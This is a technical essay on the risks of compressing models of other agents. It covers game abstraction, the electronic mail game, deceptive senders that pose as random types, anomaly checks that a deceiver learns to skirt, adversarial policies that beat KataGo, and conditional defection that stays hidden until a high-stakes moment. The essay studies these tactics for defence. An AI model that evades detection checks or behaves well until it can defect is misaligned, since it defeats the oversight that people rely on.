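*A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) sets out when one can limit the loss in advance. Earlier guarantees require each merged decision point to lead to a similar set of possible continuations, with similar payoffs and similar probabilities for chance events such as the deal. They also require matching outcomes to follow from the same sequence of decisions in the abstract game, a condition that the best practical poker methods do not satisfy. One of these guarantees, from Kroer and Sandholm's *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014), allows players to forget what they knew earlier. Its bound grows in proportion to the height of the game tree, and the paper leaves combining it with practical algorithms to future research.

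Similar payoffs are not enough to make a merge safe. In one of Kroer and Sandholm's examples, a player chooses left or right in two situations with identical possible payoffs. The other player can tell the situations apart and rewards left in one and right in the other. A player who distinguishes them earns the reward every time, while a player who merges them earns it half the time whatever she does. The rewarding player here is indifferent between its own options, but Kroer and Sandholm also give a zero-sum example in which a merge with no payoff error still loses a player ½ in a game with payoffs between −1 and 1. The client would be in a similar position if she merged two kinds of job because they pay the same, but a contractor delivered on one and defected on the other.

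Kroer and Sandholm also derive an exact error formula that applies to many more abstractions. It depends on the strategy the player ends up with and on the opponent's best response to that strategy, so it can be used to explain a loss after the player has solved the abstract game, but not to predict which abstraction will be safe.

Recent research has improved methods for merging situations. To save memory, many poker programs discard information about how a hand developed in earlier rounds. *KrwEmd* (2025) calls the resulting problem excessive abstraction, because discarding this history entirely groups together hands that differ significantly. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves a version of the earlier result on safe refinement, and this version also requires a complete model of the opponent and players who forget nothing.

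*Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) groups poker hands by their value in play instead of their chance of winning. Li and Huang run a standard solving algorithm on the full game for a few iterations, record the value of each hand at every decision point, and merge hands with similar values. After ten iterations the strategy is still far from equilibrium, but the ranking of hands by value is almost final. The method can separate hands that are equally weak but play differently. For example, when three hearts are on the table, a hand with the ace of hearts and nothing else may have little chance of winning, but its owner can bluff more often, knowing the opponent cannot have the best flush.

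Li and Huang tested their method on the last betting round of Texas Hold'em, where a player can have 1,081 different hands. With the hands sorted into 200 groups, the resulting strategy was exploitable for 0.14% of the pot, compared with 0.19% when hands were grouped by their chance of winning. The difference was larger in a variant with two sets of shared cards, where a hand can be strong on one set and weak on the other. With 50 groups, ranking hands on a single scale left the strategy exploitable for 5.6% of the pot. Ranking them separately on each set reduced this to 0.27%, and Li and Huang's method to 0.17%. But the method has to run on the full game first, so it only suits games small enough for that.

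Li and Huang support their method with measurements. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) likewise tests its abstraction, which a neural network learns, by solving the abstract game and measuring how exploitable the resulting strategy is in the original game. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) also calculates an exact best response in the original game. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) says that finer abstractions should usually produce better strategies but can still produce worse ones. In a game too large for an exact best response, researchers can look for weaknesses as Lisý and Bowling did, but failing to find any does not prove that a strategy is safe. A player in such a game may have to limit how much it risks by relying on its abstraction.

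## How many layers of beliefs about beliefs can be dropped?

A modeller can save work by merging similar hands or states, which leaves fewer situations to consider, and also by limiting how many layers of beliefs its model includes. The first layer is what an agent believes about the world, and the second is what it believes about the other agent's first layer. No program can compute exact plans for infinitely many layers in general, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define finitely nested models, which stop after a chosen number of layers. The agent at the bottom has beliefs only about the world and treats everyone else as noise.

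A famous example from game theory shows that leaving out the higher layers of beliefs about beliefs can reverse the prediction, even though it is hard to imagine anyone acting on the hundredth layer.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) adapts a puzzle from computer science about two generals who want to attack an enemy together. The enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong. The table shows slightly simplified payoffs from *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014).

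| | Enemy is weak | Enemy is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1 each | −2 each |
| One attacks alone | −2 for the attacker, 0 for the other | −2 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 0 each | 0 each |

Only the first general learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, her computer sends a message to the second general's computer, which automatically sends a confirmation. Her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each general then sees how many messages his or her own computer sent and decides what to do. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the enemy is weak, the two computers send a total of 100 messages on average.

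A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on through every layer. If it were common knowledge that the enemy is weak, the generals could attack together and earn 1 each. After a hundred messages, they seem to almost have common knowledge of this.

But consider a general whose last message got no reply. Either that message got lost, which had probability $\varepsilon$, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which had probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. The probability that the general's own message was the one lost is therefore

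$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon},$$

which is always more than one half. The rest follows by induction:

1. If the enemy is strong, the first general does not attack.
2. If the second general has received nothing, he thinks the enemy is strong with probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 99% when $\varepsilon=0.01$. He does not attack either.
3. If the first general has sent one message, it probably got lost, and then the second general will hold back. Even if he is certain to attack when the message arrives, attacking is worth at most $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)-2}{2-\varepsilon}$ to her, which is below −½. She does not attack.
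4. If the second general has sent one confirmation, it probably got lost. In that case the first general has sent only one message and, by step 3, holds back. He does not attack.

The same argument applies to two messages, then three, and so on. Neither general ever attacks, however many messages get through.

The generals cannot solve this by agreeing to attack whenever the first message arrives. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that plan would give the first general an average payoff of 0.97 when the enemy is weak. But if her first message gets no reply, she does better by breaking the agreement. The second general then needs to know that his confirmation arrived, so the plan fails.

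### What a shallow model predicts

Suppose the first general uses a model with a limited number of levels. A level 0 player always attacks, and a player at each higher level gives the best response to a counterpart exactly one level below. At level 1, the first general attacks as soon as she knows the enemy is weak. At level 2, she expects the second general to attack only if he has received a message, so she waits for his confirmation. Her computer has sent two messages by then. After that, every two extra levels make her wait for one more confirmation.

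At level 10 she attacks once her computer has sent six messages. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this happens about 90% of the time when the enemy is weak. If the second general reasons without limit, he never attacks, and she loses 2 each time. If he reasons at level 9, as she assumes, he attacks too and she earns 1. Her decision also depends on how she assumes players at level 0 behave. If they never attack, nobody attacks at any level.

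In this model, no single number of messages is enough to make players of every level attack. Strzalecki proves that a finite number can be enough if players have less extreme beliefs about each other. Attacking a weak enemy is worthwhile if the other general is at least two-thirds likely to attack. Suppose every player above level 3 thinks that more than two thirds of the others are at level 3 or below, and players at those levels attack after a few messages. Then the higher-level players will attack too, after at most one more message. The result still holds if some players reason without limit, as long as there are not too many of them.

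People sometimes coordinate in this game. In an experiment by Colin Camerer that Strzalecki describes, players at first attacked successfully after a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, they needed more and more messages, until coordination became impossible. A shallow model would have predicted their early play well but their later play badly. Strzalecki notes that people have behaved differently in similar coordination games, so the pattern may not be general.

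### The same first layers, opposite actions

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, show that storing more layers does not solve the problem. They compare two versions of the email game in which half of all messages get lost. In both, each general gets $\theta$ if both attack, $\theta-1$ for attacking alone, and 0 for holding back. The computers exchange messages only if $\theta = 2/5$.

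In the first version, $\theta$ could instead have been −2/5, and the usual induction leads both generals to hold back. In the second version, the alternative was 6/5, which makes attacking best whatever the other general does. A second general who has received nothing thinks this alternative has a probability of 2/3, so he attacks. At every later step, a general expects the other to attack with a probability of at least 2/3, which makes attacking worth at least

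$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac25-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac35=\tfrac1{15}.$$

Everyone therefore attacks. After enough messages, the generals in both versions know that $\theta=2/5$, know that the other knows it, and so on for as many layers as the modeller chooses to store. A modeller that stores only those layers cannot tell the versions apart, so whichever action it predicts will be wrong in one of them.

The general theorem concerns *rationalizable* actions, the ones left after repeatedly eliminating every action that is not a best response to any belief about the remaining ones. If an agent from a model with finitely many types has several rationalizable actions, then for each of these actions and any number of layers $k$, there is another agent whose first $k$ layers of beliefs are almost identical but for whom that action is the only rationalizable one.

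To prove this, Weinstein and Yildiz start with an action that is an agent's only best response to some belief about what its counterpart will do. They replace each action in that belief with a type of counterpart for whom the action is best no matter what anyone else does. The agent's beliefs about the payoffs stay the same, but the starting action is now its only rational choice. They then repeat the construction one layer higher.

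The proof requires *richness*, which means that each action is the best one, whatever others do, under some payoffs that the agents might consider possible. The theorem is not a problem if an agent has only one rationalizable action to begin with, since small enough changes to its beliefs leave that action unchanged.

### When two agents' beliefs are close

If agreement on many layers does not make two agents behave alike, a modeller needs another test of whether one can stand in for the other. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, base their test on behaviour. They let players choose any action whose expected payoff is within a margin $s$ of the best. For each agent, they find the smallest margin at which each action in each game is rationalizable. A sequence of agents gets *strategically close* to another agent if the difference between their smallest margins shrinks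 to zero for every action in every game.

In the email game, a general for whom the enemy's weakness is common knowledge can attack with a margin of zero. After any finite number of messages, the margin is at least $(1+\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$, or about 0.51 when $\varepsilon=0.01$, even though more messages make the generals' beliefs match the common-knowledge case at more layers.

Dekel and colleagues also prove that an agent from a model with finitely many types can come as strategically close as one likes to any agent, even one with infinitely many distinct layers of belief. A model with few types can still determine every layer. For example, one type per general is enough to represent common knowledge that the enemy is weak, if each type is certain that the enemy is weak and that it faces the other type. A modeller with limited memory may therefore do better by merging types than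 by cutting off layers.

The proof gives no quick way to find the right types. Dekel and colleagues have no description of strategic closeness in terms of beliefs alone, so a modeller cannot check it by comparing two agents' beliefs. The approximation may also need types whose beliefs could not have come from a common prior. The test for closeness can't be relaxed much, since *Uniform topologies on types* (2010) explains that an analyst who allows any larger set of errors in beliefs will make some prediction that is not robust.

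### Is the information too contrived?

One objection is that the email game depends on a very particular way of spreading information. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both generals in the same way, which makes coordination possible if messages rarely fail. With the payoffs in the table and independent failures, a general who receives the mediator's message can attack if $\varepsilon$ is at most one third, because the other general has then received it with probability at least two thirds. The generals need no confirmations and share fewer layers of knowledge than after a long exchange of emails.

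*Faulty Communication* finds that coordination still fails when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. Weinstein and Yildiz also describe an example by Carlsson and van Damme that involves no messages. Two players have the payoffs $\theta$, $\theta-1$ and 0 from before, and each measures $\theta$ with a small error. If $\theta$ were known to be 0.4, both attacking and holding back would be rationalizable, but with the errors only holding back is. A player thinks the other's measurement is about equally likely to be lower or higher than her own. If players with lower measurements hold back, attacking is worth at most about $\theta-\tfrac12$ to her, so she attacks only if her measurement is above one half. Errors like these are common, although they do not produce every result the theorem allows.

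The richness condition is also open to dispute. Penta (2013) argues in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* that it is often unnecessarily demanding, because it drops every assumption the players share about payoffs. A contractor and a client may both know, for example, that walking away from a finished job unpaid is never best, whatever the possible payoffs. But keeping some shared assumptions does not always help. Weinstein and Yildiz prove a similar result for repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, and it holds even if the players believe that the repeated game's payoffs are common knowledge.

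A related dispute is about which situations count as similar. In the version of the email game where everyone attacks, the generals initially gave $\theta=6/5$ a probability of one half, whereas a modeller who takes $\theta=2/5$ for granted gives it zero. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that if only small changes to the initial probabilities are allowed, some nearby games lead both generals to hold back, but none leads both to attack. They reply that many real situations have no known starting point, only the beliefs agents happen to have. A modeller that knows how its counterpart got its information can therefore rule out many of the troublesome cases.

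### What extra layers earn in practice

The theorems show what deep layers can do, but not how often agents benefit from tracking them. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) simulates agents that reason to different depths. In rock, paper, scissors, a zero-order agent whose opponent has mostly played paper expects more paper and plays scissors. A first-order agent assumes its opponent reasons this way about it. If the first-order agent has mostly played paper, it expects its opponent to play scissors, so it plays rock. A second-order agent assumes its opponent may be first-order, and so on. Each agent compares the predictions from all the orders available to it and learns which to trust. Its learning speed, from 0 to 1, determines how much weight it gives to the latest round.

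De Weerd and colleagues tested four zero-sum games: rock-paper-scissors, two versions of it with five actions, and Limited Bidding. In each round of Limited Bidding, both players play one of their tokens, numbered 1 to 5, and the higher token wins. The researchers played each agent against an opponent one order lower, at every combination of learning speeds in steps of 0.02. The table shows how the higher-order agent did.

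| Orders | Rock, paper, scissors | Limited Bidding (scores from −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First against zero | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Second against first | Wins by slightly less | Wins by 0.13 less on average |
| Third against second | Wins by a small margin, and can lose to slow learners | Scores above 0.1 only if the opponent doesn't learn |
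| Fourth against third | Wins only if it learns faster | No advantage |

The third-order agent does badly because its opponent does not stay predictable. Once the agent outguesses a second-order opponent, all the opponent's predictions fail, and the opponent goes back to zero-order play. The third-order agent adjusts by playing like a first-order agent, which the opponent can predict, so the opponent changes again. Third-order reasoning also added little in a five-action game where each action still had a single best response, so the small number of actions in the original game does not explain the result. In the other five-action game, two actions beat each action, which made opponents harder to predict and generally reduced the advantage of deeper reasoning.

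Additional experiments suggested that in rock, paper, scissors an agent gains more from remembering its opponent's past moves than from representing its opponent's beliefs. At least in simple games, an agent with limited space may therefore do better to store a longer record of moves than a deeper model of beliefs. In Limited Bidding, however, modelling beliefs brought benefits that memory did not.

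The useful depth depends on the task. De Weerd also studied negotiations in which the parties did not know each other's interests. First-order reasoning helped only a little, but second-order reasoning helped a lot, because it let an agent consider what its partner would learn from its offers. Human participants also used second-order reasoning when their partner was capable of it. Language models may reach the limit at a shallower depth, because further layers built on estimates as poor as GPT-5.4's in the hide-and-seek games could add more error than insight.

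### Which games need deep models

Weinstein and Yildiz use the result that the first $k$ rounds of eliminating actions depend only on the first $k$ layers of belief. So if a single action is left after three rounds, a modeller that trusts its counterpart to reason that far can drop every layer above the third. In the email game, each extra message adds another round, so no fixed number of layers is always enough.

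Payoffs also matter. Suppose a general who attacks a weak enemy alone loses $c$ instead of 2. A first general who has sent one message can then expect a payoff of up to $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)-c}{2-\varepsilon}$ from attacking. If $c$ is below $1-\varepsilon$, this is positive and the induction stops at its third step. With $c=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the generals can agree to attack after a single message, and neither has a reason to break the agreement. The long chain forces them to hold back only if the loss from attacking alone is greater than roughly the gain from attacking together.

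In the email game, extra levels can only make a general wait longer, so their effects add up. In rock, paper, scissors, the move chosen at each level beats the move chosen at the level below, so the moves repeat every three levels. A modeller gains little from adding levels in this second game unless it knows where its counterpart stops. If it does know, reasoning one level further can be valuable and can even let it mislead the counterpart.

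A modeller that does not know how deeply the other agent reasons can compute its own best action at several depths and see whether the answer changes. It should not stop as soon as two neighbouring depths agree, because a greater depth can still change the answer. For example, the first general attacks after two messages at levels 2 and 3 but waits for a third at level 4.

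## What can another agent gain by knowing how it is modelled?

A counterpart that knows how deeply a modeller reasons can exploit that limit. It can also exploit other kinds of compression. When a modeller merges types, situations or histories, it cannot tell some behaviours apart and responds to them in the same way. A counterpart that knows which behaviours these are can choose the one that benefits it most, even if that one does the modeller the most harm.

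Let $G$ be such a class, $x_G$ the modeller's response to it, and $u(x_G,t)$ the modeller's payoff if the counterpart turns out to be member $t$. A counterpart that takes no notice of the model gives the modeller the average of $u$ over the class, weighted by how common each member is. A counterpart that knows $x_G$, and itself earns $v(x_G,t)$, gives the modeller

$$u(x_G,t^*),\qquad t^*=\arg\max_{t\in G} v(x_G,t).$$

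In a zero-sum game, $t^*$ is the worst member of the class for the modeller, however rare it used to be.

Suppose the client gives a large job to any contractor who has done five small ones perfectly. In the original market, about 1.2% of contractors with such a record are conditional, and her rule earns her 84 per large job, compared with 70 if she inspects. Once contractors learn the rule, anyone who wants to steal a large deposit can get one by first doing five small jobs perfectly. If more than about 2.5% of the contractors with perfect records intend to steal, she would earn more by inspecting everyone. If all of them do, she loses 1,000 on every large job. The bound of $2\delta R$ on her loss was fairly small because her model was wrong about only 1% of contractors, but when contractors know the rule, their choices determine $\delta$.

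Some merges stay harmless even when the counterpart knows about them, for example if the client inspects every job. The counterpart can exploit a merged class only if the modeller's payoff still depends on which member it meets and the counterpart prefers a member that is bad for the modeller.

However, a summary that loses nothing against an indifferent counterpart can become dangerous when the counterpart knows what it records. A contractor who knows that the client records only how many jobs he has done and how many he has failed can save his one failure for the most valuable job. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies opponents who respond only to how often a player has made each move, which lets the player lure them into a mistake.

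An agent can sometimes use such knowledge without risk. In *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025), one player of a zero-sum game knows what its opponent has observed, and knows that the opponent expects it to follow its equilibrium policy. It can therefore calculate the probability of each of the opponent's next moves and choose the best reply, assuming both return to equilibrium afterwards. The paper proves that the player's average payoff never falls below what it could have guaranteed itself anyway.

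If two agents share a goal, both gain when the modelled agent chooses actions that correct the modeller's beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) trains an agent by calculating how its actions will change the other agent's beliefs over the next few steps. The reward determines whether the agent learns to cooperate, conceal or confuse.

### A sender who poses as random

In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated a game in which one player exploits the other's short list of types. In each of the 12 rounds, the sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything.

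The receiver models the sender as one of three types. The first makes offers at random. The second wants to keep more than a tenth of the money, and the third wants to keep more than half. Both of these open with an offer close to zero and raise it after each rejection until they reach their limit. None of the three types models the receiver. Against a sender with a limit, the receiver does best to reject low offers until they stop improving. Rejecting a random sender's offer doesn't affect the next one, so the receiver should accept whatever that sender offers.

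A sender one level deeper can simulate the receiver's reasoning, and it uses this to pass for a random sender. It opens with a relatively high offer, which a sender with a limit would rarely make. If senders choose with as much noise as the receiver does, a sender with a limit opens with 0.5 about 0.4% of the time, and a random sender does so 9% of the time. A single offer of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds that the sender is random by about 21. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver goes on accepting them. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so a run of low offers is still consistent with one.

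On average, the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's own limit. The receiver never changed its behaviour. It correctly applied Bayesian updating over the three types, and "random" was the best explanation among them. That type acts as a merged class for any behaviour the receiver cannot otherwise explain, and the receiver responds to it by accepting everything.

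### The same trick one level up

If the receiver's list of possible senders were extended to include the deceptive one, a sender who reasons one level deeper would have the same advantage. Alon and colleagues demonstrate this in a zero-sum game with two payoff tables, one of which is chosen at random and used for all 12 rounds. The column player pays the row player the amount shown in the table, and neither player sees any payoffs until the end.

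| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the first table applies and only the row player knows it. A simple row player chooses the top row, which averages 2 against random columns, while the bottom row averages ⅔. The column player infers the table from this, picks the middle column and loses nothing. A deeper row player opens with the bottom row instead. The column player concludes that the second table applies, picks the left column and loses 4. Across these games, the average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points.

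A column player that reasons one level deeper recognises the bluff. It picks the right column while the row player is in the bottom row, and gains 2 a round. The row player now has the same problem its victim had. Its model includes no column player that could see through the bluff, so the row player attributes the strange moves to noise.

### Testing whether any known type fits

Alon and colleagues therefore keep the list of types unchanged and add checks for whether any type on it could have produced what the modeller has seen. They call the resulting agent ℵ-IPOMDP, after the Hebrew letter aleph.

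The first check concerns behaviour. For a type whose actions do not depend on earlier rounds, the agent compares the share of rounds $\hat F(a)$ in which the counterpart took action $a$ with the probability $F(a)$ that the type predicts. The behaviour is *typical* of that type if, for every action,

$$|\hat F(a)-F(a)|\le \delta\,F(a).$$

Short histories make this condition hard to meet. A truly random sender has less than one chance in a thousand of making all 11 possible offers within 12 rounds, and any missing offer violates the condition for every $\delta$ below 1. Alon and colleagues therefore allow $\delta$ to change from round to round.

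Most types react to what has happened, and for them the agent uses gzip, a file compression program. It simulates many sequences of actions that the type might have produced, then compresses each of them and the real sequence. The real sequence passes if its compression ratio lies between the $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ percentiles of the simulated ones, which is the middle 80% when $\delta=0.1$. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a supposedly random sender that keeps offering a tenth will stand out.

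In the second check, the agent simulates the total payoff it should have earned against each type by now, and rejects the type if its actual total lies outside a range set by another parameter, $\omega$. A deceiver usually gains at the modeller's expense, so this check is harder to avoid than one on behaviour alone. For example, a receiver that believes the sender is random expects an average offer of one half, and a long run of offers of one tenth will contradict that.

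A type stays on the list only if it passes both checks in every round. When no types are left, the agent stops using its beliefs about the counterpart and switches to a fallback policy. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every offer for the rest of the game, which economists call a grim trigger. In the zero-sum game, it plays the minimax policy, the one with the best worst case.

### What the checks gained and cost

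Rejecting every offer hurts the receiver too, but the deeper sender can simulate the receiver and knows that it would carry out the threat. In the simulations, the sender still posed as random but had to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible total. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\omega=0.3$, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The narrower gap did not reliably increase the receiver's reward. Across a grid of settings, some left the reward about the same as without checks, and others reduced it by more than half. The sender that wants to keep more than half of the money took part only if the checks were loose, because strict ones would have forced it to make unprofitable offers. The sender with the lower limit adapted for as long as that was profitable, then set off the alarm and ended the exchange. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed,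 Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), Alon's summary of his research, describes the checks as improving the agent's payoff over the baseline, but in the ultimatum game that depends on the settings.

No setting was best against all the senders, and strict checks most clearly hurt the receiver when the sender really was random. As the algorithm is written, $\omega=0.3$ accepts only the middle 40% of simulated totals, so a random sender will often fall outside that range by chance. The receiver then rejects every offer, which doesn't deter a random sender because it does not react. A receiver that accepts every random offer earns 6 units on average over the game, and a false alarm after the fourth round loses 4 of them.

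In the zero-sum game, the row player gave up much less by using the fallback. When it noticed that the column player fitted no known type, it switched to the row with the better worst case, which is also the row an honest player would choose. The column player's best response was then the column with a payoff of zero, so the row player stopped losing 2 a round.

A deceiver that knows the checks can calculate what will trigger them and narrowly avoid it. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The checks classify some behaviour as "typical", and the deceiver chooses whichever typical behaviour benefits it most. It gains less than it would without the checks because it has fewer behaviours to choose from.

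### Beating superhuman Go programs

Researchers have found the same weakness in much stronger systems. In the board game Go, players place stones to enclose territory and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it had practised mainly against opponents that chose moves the way it did.

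The attackers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's internal weights, but it could query KataGo's neural network for a move in any position, and it used the outputs to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing completely stopped this attack.

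Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. The table shows how often it won when KataGo used different numbers of search steps per move.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
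| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it does not win by being good at Go. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. In effect, KataGo had merged safe rings with rings that were about to die.

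The adversary also planned with a compressed model of KataGo, which played without any search, although KataGo itself searched in most of these games. A version that simulated KataGo's full search did no better in the tests Wang and colleagues had enough compute to run, where KataGo used up to 128 search steps. An exploiter needs to know only the part of the modeller that produces the mistake. A Go expert in the group learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

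### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and in one test against a later network it won none of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 steps.

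In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had been much extended by then. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was the cause of the weakness.

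| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Offers KataGo a bad exchange of stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
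| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of this research, the 65% in the second row fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 steps. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games once the defender used 4,096 steps. After nine rounds of training, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier attackers it had practised against. It had learned to answer particular attacks, but an attacker could beat it again by using a ring with a differently shaped group of stones inside. Human players hardly notice the difference between these rings and can answer them all in much the same way.

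Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent ring-shaped groups as a category, which amateurs easily learn to do. Since changing the network's design did not help, they suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it evaluates wrongly.

A defence can therefore look much better than it is if the test uses an old attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found the same problem in other learned agents. It ran 432 versions of one attack, each with different training settings, against six defences. The strongest 5% of versions against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another, so an attack tuned to beat one defence was often a poor test of another.

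The Go results measure what an adversary can gain under conditions that favour it, because KataGo stayed frozen while the adversary trained against it for as long as the researchers' resources allowed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might be harder to beat if it kept learning during an attack or checked for signs of one.

### Noticing that a model is wrong

Ordinary learning does not always correct a compressed model, even after heavy losses. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses between honesty and deception without knowing how likely it is to get caught. Suppose deception pays only if that probability is below 0.3. The true probability is 0.5, but the agent's model allows only values between 0.05 and 0.2. Getting caught repeatedly will raise its estimate to at most 0.2, so it will keep deceiving. Similarly, more low offers could not lead the ultimatum receiver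 to a type that was not on its list.

The modeller can get out of this trap by checking whether any type fits the evidence well, not just which type fits best. It can do this without understanding the deceiver. By simulating the types it knows, the modeller can estimate how often the check would raise a false alarm, but it can't estimate how often the check would miss a deceiver because it has no model of one to simulate.

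Making the modeller more suspicious has its own drawbacks. Alon reports that agents with deeper models of others are better at seeing through bluffs but more inclined to read intentions into random or harmless behaviour. In his earlier simulations of a buyer and a seller, buyers learned to feign interest in the item they wanted less. Sellers that understood this gave the buyer's behaviour less weight as evidence, so they learned less from it.

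Once the modeller rejects its model, it needs a policy whose payoff does not depend on that model. The row player had one, because the minimax row is easy to work out from a table of six numbers. A Go program has no such policy, because the game has about $10^{172}$ possible positions and nobody can compute minimax play for it. The program could search for longer when something seems wrong, but KataGo still lost most of its games with 10 million steps of search.

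The alarm also has to come early enough to limit the loss. In the ultimatum game no single round is worth more than one unit, so a receiver that notices the deception in round five has lost little. Alon and colleagues warn that a counterpart may instead behave well and then betray the agent at the last minute. For example, a contractor who does every small job perfectly passes both checks until he gets a large job, and he already has the deposit for it by the time the client's earnings look wrong.

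## Why do models fitted to observed behaviour miss conditional defection?

A contractor who has only done small jobs has left no evidence of what he would do with a large one. Better statistics or a longer record will not help his client as long as all the jobs are small.

### Equal likelihoods

Fitting a model usually means preferring policies that make the observed actions probable. Suppose the record covers $T$ decisions, and that after history $h_t$ the counterpart took action $a_t$. The probability of these actions under a policy $\pi$ is

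$$\Pr(\text{record}\mid\pi)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t).$$

Only histories that occurred appear in this product. If two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ agree on all of them, they make the record equally probable, whatever they would do elsewhere. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\pi\mid\text{record})}{\Pr(\pi'\mid\text{record})}=\frac{\Pr(\pi)}{\Pr(\pi')},$$

so the modeller ends with the same odds it started with. Statisticians say that such data do not *identify* the policy. More data help only if they include a history on which the policies differ. The difference need not involve a new kind of job. A contractor who plans to steal the deposit on his 21st job looks just like a careful one for the first 20, even if all the jobs are identical.

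The modeller therefore has to choose between the two policies on other grounds, usually simplicity. One common rule gives a policy a prior probability proportional to $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length of its shortest description in bits. "Always deliver" is shorter than "deliver unless the job is large". If the extra clause takes 10 bits, the shorter policy is 1,024 times as probable before the first job. A thousand small jobs leave that ratio unchanged, because an agent following either policy would deliver them, so a modeller that keeps only the most probable policy discards the exception for large jobs.

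Simpler models often predict better, because needless clauses tend to fit accidents in the data. People usually correct a model that is too simple once it starts to make errors, but the model "always deliver" makes none until the first large job.

### Twenty clean jobs

Suppose a contractor completes 20 small jobs without a failure. The table shows how the client should revise her probabilities.

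| Type | Before | Chance of 20 clean jobs | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 79% | 100% | 98.73% |
| Careless | 20% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Conditional | 1% | 100% | 1.25% |

The record almost rules out the careless type. That type's 20% probability is divided between the other two in proportion to their earlier probabilities, so the probability of the conditional type rises from 1% to 1.25%. Further small jobs will not raise it further.

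If $q$ is the probability that he is conditional, handing over a large job is worth about $100(1-q)-1{,}000q$, while inspecting is worth 70. She should inspect only if $q$ is above 30/1,100, or about 2.7%. At 1.25%, handing the job over is worth about 86, so she should hand it over.

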